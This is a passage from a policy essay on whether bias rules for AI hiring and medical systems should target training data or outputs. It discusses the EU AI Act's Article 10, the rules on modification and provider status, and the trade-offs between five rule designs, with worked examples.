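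Employers that collect no demographic data may use test data, and the city requires only that they explain it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits, list data requirements and data reliability among their main difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Replacing the output test with a data audit wouldn't solve this, because an auditor also needs to know who belongs to each group to count the groups in a training set. The people in a web collection like LAION-400M never stated their race. An employer can ask its applicants, and more of them may answer if it explains why it wants the information.

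## What the findings mean for writing data rules

The experiments give less reason to expect that correcting a dataset will correct the model, but there are other reasons to regulate data. Lawmakers can also regulate outputs, and each approach addresses some of the objections to the other.

### The case for acting on data

One reason is that faults cost less to fix before training, when the developer pays only to repair the dataset. Fixing the data afterwards also means paying to train the model again, so developers usually patch the finished model instead. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize this habit in *Position*, calling it "fix it in post". (Biderman also led the Pythia experiment.) When the image generator DALL·E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but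 the model's associations stayed the same, so a company using the model without the extra words would presumably still get mostly white men. The paper also cites studies in which further training on harmless data undid a model's safety training.

Early repair saves money only if the developer knows what to repair. An inspection can find missing patients or wrong diagnoses before training starts. Harmful associations are harder to identify without first testing a model, which the OLMo 2 researchers did. Some gaps are also easier to close after training, for example by adjusting the decision thresholds, as in the census experiment.

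Documentation is another reason. Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* that people often can't tell that an algorithm has discriminated against them. Those who suspect it rarely have access to the model or its training data, so discrimination is hard to prove in court. A record of whom the data covers and which biases the developer found would give a regulator or judge something to examine, and would make it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know about those biases.

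Training data records help claimants only if claimants can see them, and the AI Act's technical documentation goes to regulators. Even complete records may not explain a bias, as the search through OLMo 2's fine-tuning conversations showed. A rejected applicant would often learn more from the tool's selection rates for men and women.

Output tests do not reliably reveal errors that affect groups missing or rare in the test data. Suppose a vendor takes its training and test records from the same archive, and only three of the 1,000 test applicants trained abroad. If the software wrongly rejects 30 percent of such applicants, there is a 34 percent chance that the test shows no mistakes on these three. With 50 such applicants, that chance is practically zero.

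The evidence supports stricter representativeness rules for test data than for training data, but Article 10 of the AI Act applies the same standard to both. In the medical experiments, leaving a group out of the training data sometimes hardly affected how well the model worked for that group. But if the test data leaves a group out, testing can't show how well the model works for it.

### The case for acting on outputs

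If software rejects an applicant because she is a woman, she suffers the same harm whether the cause is the corpus, post-training, the prompt or the cut-off. A rule about outputs covers all these causes. It also lets developers choose whichever remedy works and lets regulators check the result without understanding trillions of words of training text.

A statistical test can also miss a real disparity, and how often it does so depends partly on factors unrelated to fairness, such as how many applicants an employer accepts. In an example from Deck and colleagues with 1,800 male and 200 female applicants, a standard test is 6 percentage points less likely to miss the same gap in hiring rates if the employer accepts 780 people than if it accepts 980. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, accepting 700 people instead of 900 makes a difference of only 0.8 points. Deck and colleagues call for guidance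 on which tests to use and what error rates to tolerate, which a law that sets only a minimum impact ratio doesn't provide.

Another weakness is "fairness hacking", Meding's (2025) term in *It's complicated* for choosing the metric that makes a system look fair. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying the metric. They would need to do so for each use, because a metric that suits hiring may be wrong for diagnosis.

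A limit on disparity can also lead to remedies that may be unlawful. For example, a lower cut-off for women would close a gap in selection rates, but it would treat some men less favorably because of their sex. Collecting better records carries less legal risk.

### What discrimination law judges

As Meding explains, EU law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which doesn't require intent, means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that puts a group at a disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim and appropriate means justify it. Both concern what happens to people, so a company can win or lose a discrimination case whether or not it complied with the data rules in Article 10.

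Deck and colleagues also write that discrimination law applies to individual cases after the fact, while under the AI Act developers are supposed to prevent discrimination in advance. The Act has no standard of its own for when unequal treatment is unlawful. Suppose a hospital's hiring software favors applicants who can work nights, and so selects fewer women. Whether that is lawful may depend on whether the hospital really needs night staff, which nobody can determine from the dataset.

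Legal scholars disagree about how much of this the Act should have resolved. While the Act was still a proposal, Hacker (2021) argued in *A legal framework for AI training data* that EU law dealt inadequately with training data, and developed quality rules for datasets that take discrimination into account. Meding finds it unclear why the final Act doesn't regulate inputs and outputs consistently. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, sees the Act as support for existing discrimination law, because the Act focuses on bias as a technical matter. On that view, Article 10 doesn't have to guarantee fair results, since discrimination law already governs them. But that law works only if people can recognize and prove discrimination, and Deck and colleagues doubt that they can.

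The Act also leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" data governance to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that this asks mainly technical experts to settle disputed questions of rights. The experts arguably lack the legitimacy to decide these questions themselves, and if they seek agreement among companies and other interested groups, they may never reach it. In January 2025, the Commission told the bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights, which helps fill gaps in their knowledge but doesn't give them more legitimacy. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticizing this arrangement is easier than finding a better one.

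Meding adds that a standard may not be able to go further than the Act. If the Act requires tests only of input data, a company that follows the standard may have a false sense of safety. Standards bodies could reasonably decide how to calculate an impact ratio and how large a sample it needs, and leave legislators to decide what ratio is acceptable.

### Rules that presume prediction

Article 10 requires providers to find and mitigate harmful biases, which assumes that they can predict, at least roughly, how data affects a model. According to Biderman and colleagues, no theory yet allows such predictions. Developers can forecast a language model's average error fairly well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, but they correct bias by trial and error.

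The paper illustrates this with the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labor statistics. It is an open problem what share of the training pictures should show women. The studies of bias amplification found that matching the statistics isn't enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result.

Biderman and colleagues don't discuss law, but their argument implies a limit on data rules. A rule can reasonably require a developer to look for skews and try to correct them, but it can't treat the correction as evidence that the model is fair, because nobody knows how to predict how the correction will affect the model's behavior.

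Auditing data is still useful, because the counts from LAION-400M were good enough to show what to test first. Biderman and colleagues also want developers to act during training, for instance by rebalancing the data when a bias starts to emerge. A data rule could support this by requiring developers to measure outputs before and after each correction, so that regulators could learn which corrections work.

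### Who is responsible after a modification

Under the AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have to determine separately whether it has become the provider of a new general-purpose model and whether it has become the provider of a high-risk system.

Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much the original took, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is classed as having systemic risk. A new provider's basic duties, such as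 documenting the model and summarizing the training data, cover only the modification and the data added for it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines are not binding.

For high-risk systems, the test is "substantial modification". The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), whoever makes such a change becomes the provider and needs a new assessment, but doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect. A company also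 becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The CERRE paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Suppose a firm wants to rank job applicants with a general-purpose language model whose developer has met all its obligations. The developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes it on 20,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning takes about 0.0004 percent of the computing power used in the original training. To reach one third, the firm would need more than 80,000 times as many applications.

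Training well below the Commission's threshold can change a model's bias, as 18.7 million tokens did in the Fraunhofer experiment. The threshold is designed to detect a different kind of change, so falling below it doesn't show that a modification left bias unchanged.

The rule on high-risk systems does cover the firm. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the firm becomes a provider even if it trains the model very little. It will have to examine its hiring records under Article 10 once that article applies. The original model's compliance helps less than one might expect, because its developer had no duty to make the corpus representative.

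Suppose half the people in the firm's records are women. In a test before fine-tuning, the model selects 40 percent of men and 38 percent of women. After fine-tuning, it selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women. The impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.70, but the AI Act doesn't count a ratio of 0.70 as a failure.

The answer is less certain if the firm starts with a vendor's hiring software that has already passed a conformity assessment. If the vendor planned in that assessment for customers to retrain the software on their own records, the vendor probably remains responsible for the retrained software. Otherwise, the firm becomes the provider only if retraining affects compliance. The firm is unlikely to know whether it does without testing, and even a fall to 0.70 might not count as affecting compliance.

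CERRE lists similar borderline cases, such as retraining on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist or replacing the underlying language model. It proposes that official guidance treat a significant change in bias as a sign of substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on this. It is also unclear whether a company becomes a provider when its recruiters use a general chatbot to compare CVs but rank the candidates themselves.

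### Five ways to write the rule

The firm's case shows how the possible rules differ:

| Rule | Main cost | Failure it addresses | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data duty alone | Collecting, labeling and documenting data for every system | Missing groups and wrong labels | Bias from the original model, prompt or cut-off |
| Output test alone | Finding enough test subjects whose group is known | Disparities from any source | Problems for groups missing from the test |
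| Both | The cost of both | Missing groups and disparities | Changes after the test |
| Data duty after a failed output test | Testing every system, investigating data only for those that fail | Disparities, with a correction aimed at a known problem | Problems the test doesn't detect |
| Retesting after each modification | Repeated tests | Bias introduced by retraining or new settings | Changes in other systems that supply its inputs |

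A data duty alone would require the firm to examine its records, but half of them concern women, so simply counting them would reveal no problem. A more thorough audit might show that past managers preferred men. Even if the firm corrected the records for that preference, the disparity might remain, as it did when researchers balanced the biographies in the occupation experiments.

An output test alone would reveal the ratio of 0.70. The firm would need about 250 men and 250 women for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap this large. For a group that makes up 2 percent of applicants, finding 250 people would take 12,500 applications, so a small employer would have to pool records or rely on the vendor. The law would also have to specify what happens after a bad result, because under New York's rule the firm could publish the ratio and keep using the model.

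Requiring both balanced training data and fair test results gives the widest protection but costs the most. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, already considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. The two duties can also conflict, because a deliberately unbalanced dataset can offset a bias in the original model. A law that imposes both should allow skewed training data if the model tests well. Otherwise, developers may have to make their models less fair to comply.

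If the data duty begins only when a system fails an output test, most of the expense falls on developers whose systems have a known problem. A developer would have to find out whether the disparity came from its own records or from the original model, and could then correct the records, switch models or change the cut-off. Of the five rules, this one best fits the evidence that corrections work better when developers know what they are correcting. But a group missing from the test can never trigger the duty, so the rule needs a permanent requirement for complete test data. Developers also find problems late under this rule, which matters less for a firm that can repeat its fine-tuning cheaply than for the developer of a large model, who has good reason to examine the corpus before training anyway.

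Retesting after each modification works best when combined with one of the other rules. The rule should require a retest after any change that could alter decisions, including a new prompt or cut-off, because the amount of computing power a change uses is a poor guide to its effect on bias. Firms can keep the cost of later tests low by running each new version on the same 500 applicants, though they should replace the applicants from time to time so that nobody tunes the tool to them. The AI Act's deletion rule makes it harder to keep a test set that includes data on ethnicity or religion.

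Even frequent retesting of one program can miss the effects of a change to another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may then work worse, because its developer tested it on the old estimates. Nobody has modified the second program, so a rule that requires retesting only after a modification would not apply to it. The hospital would have to test the two together.
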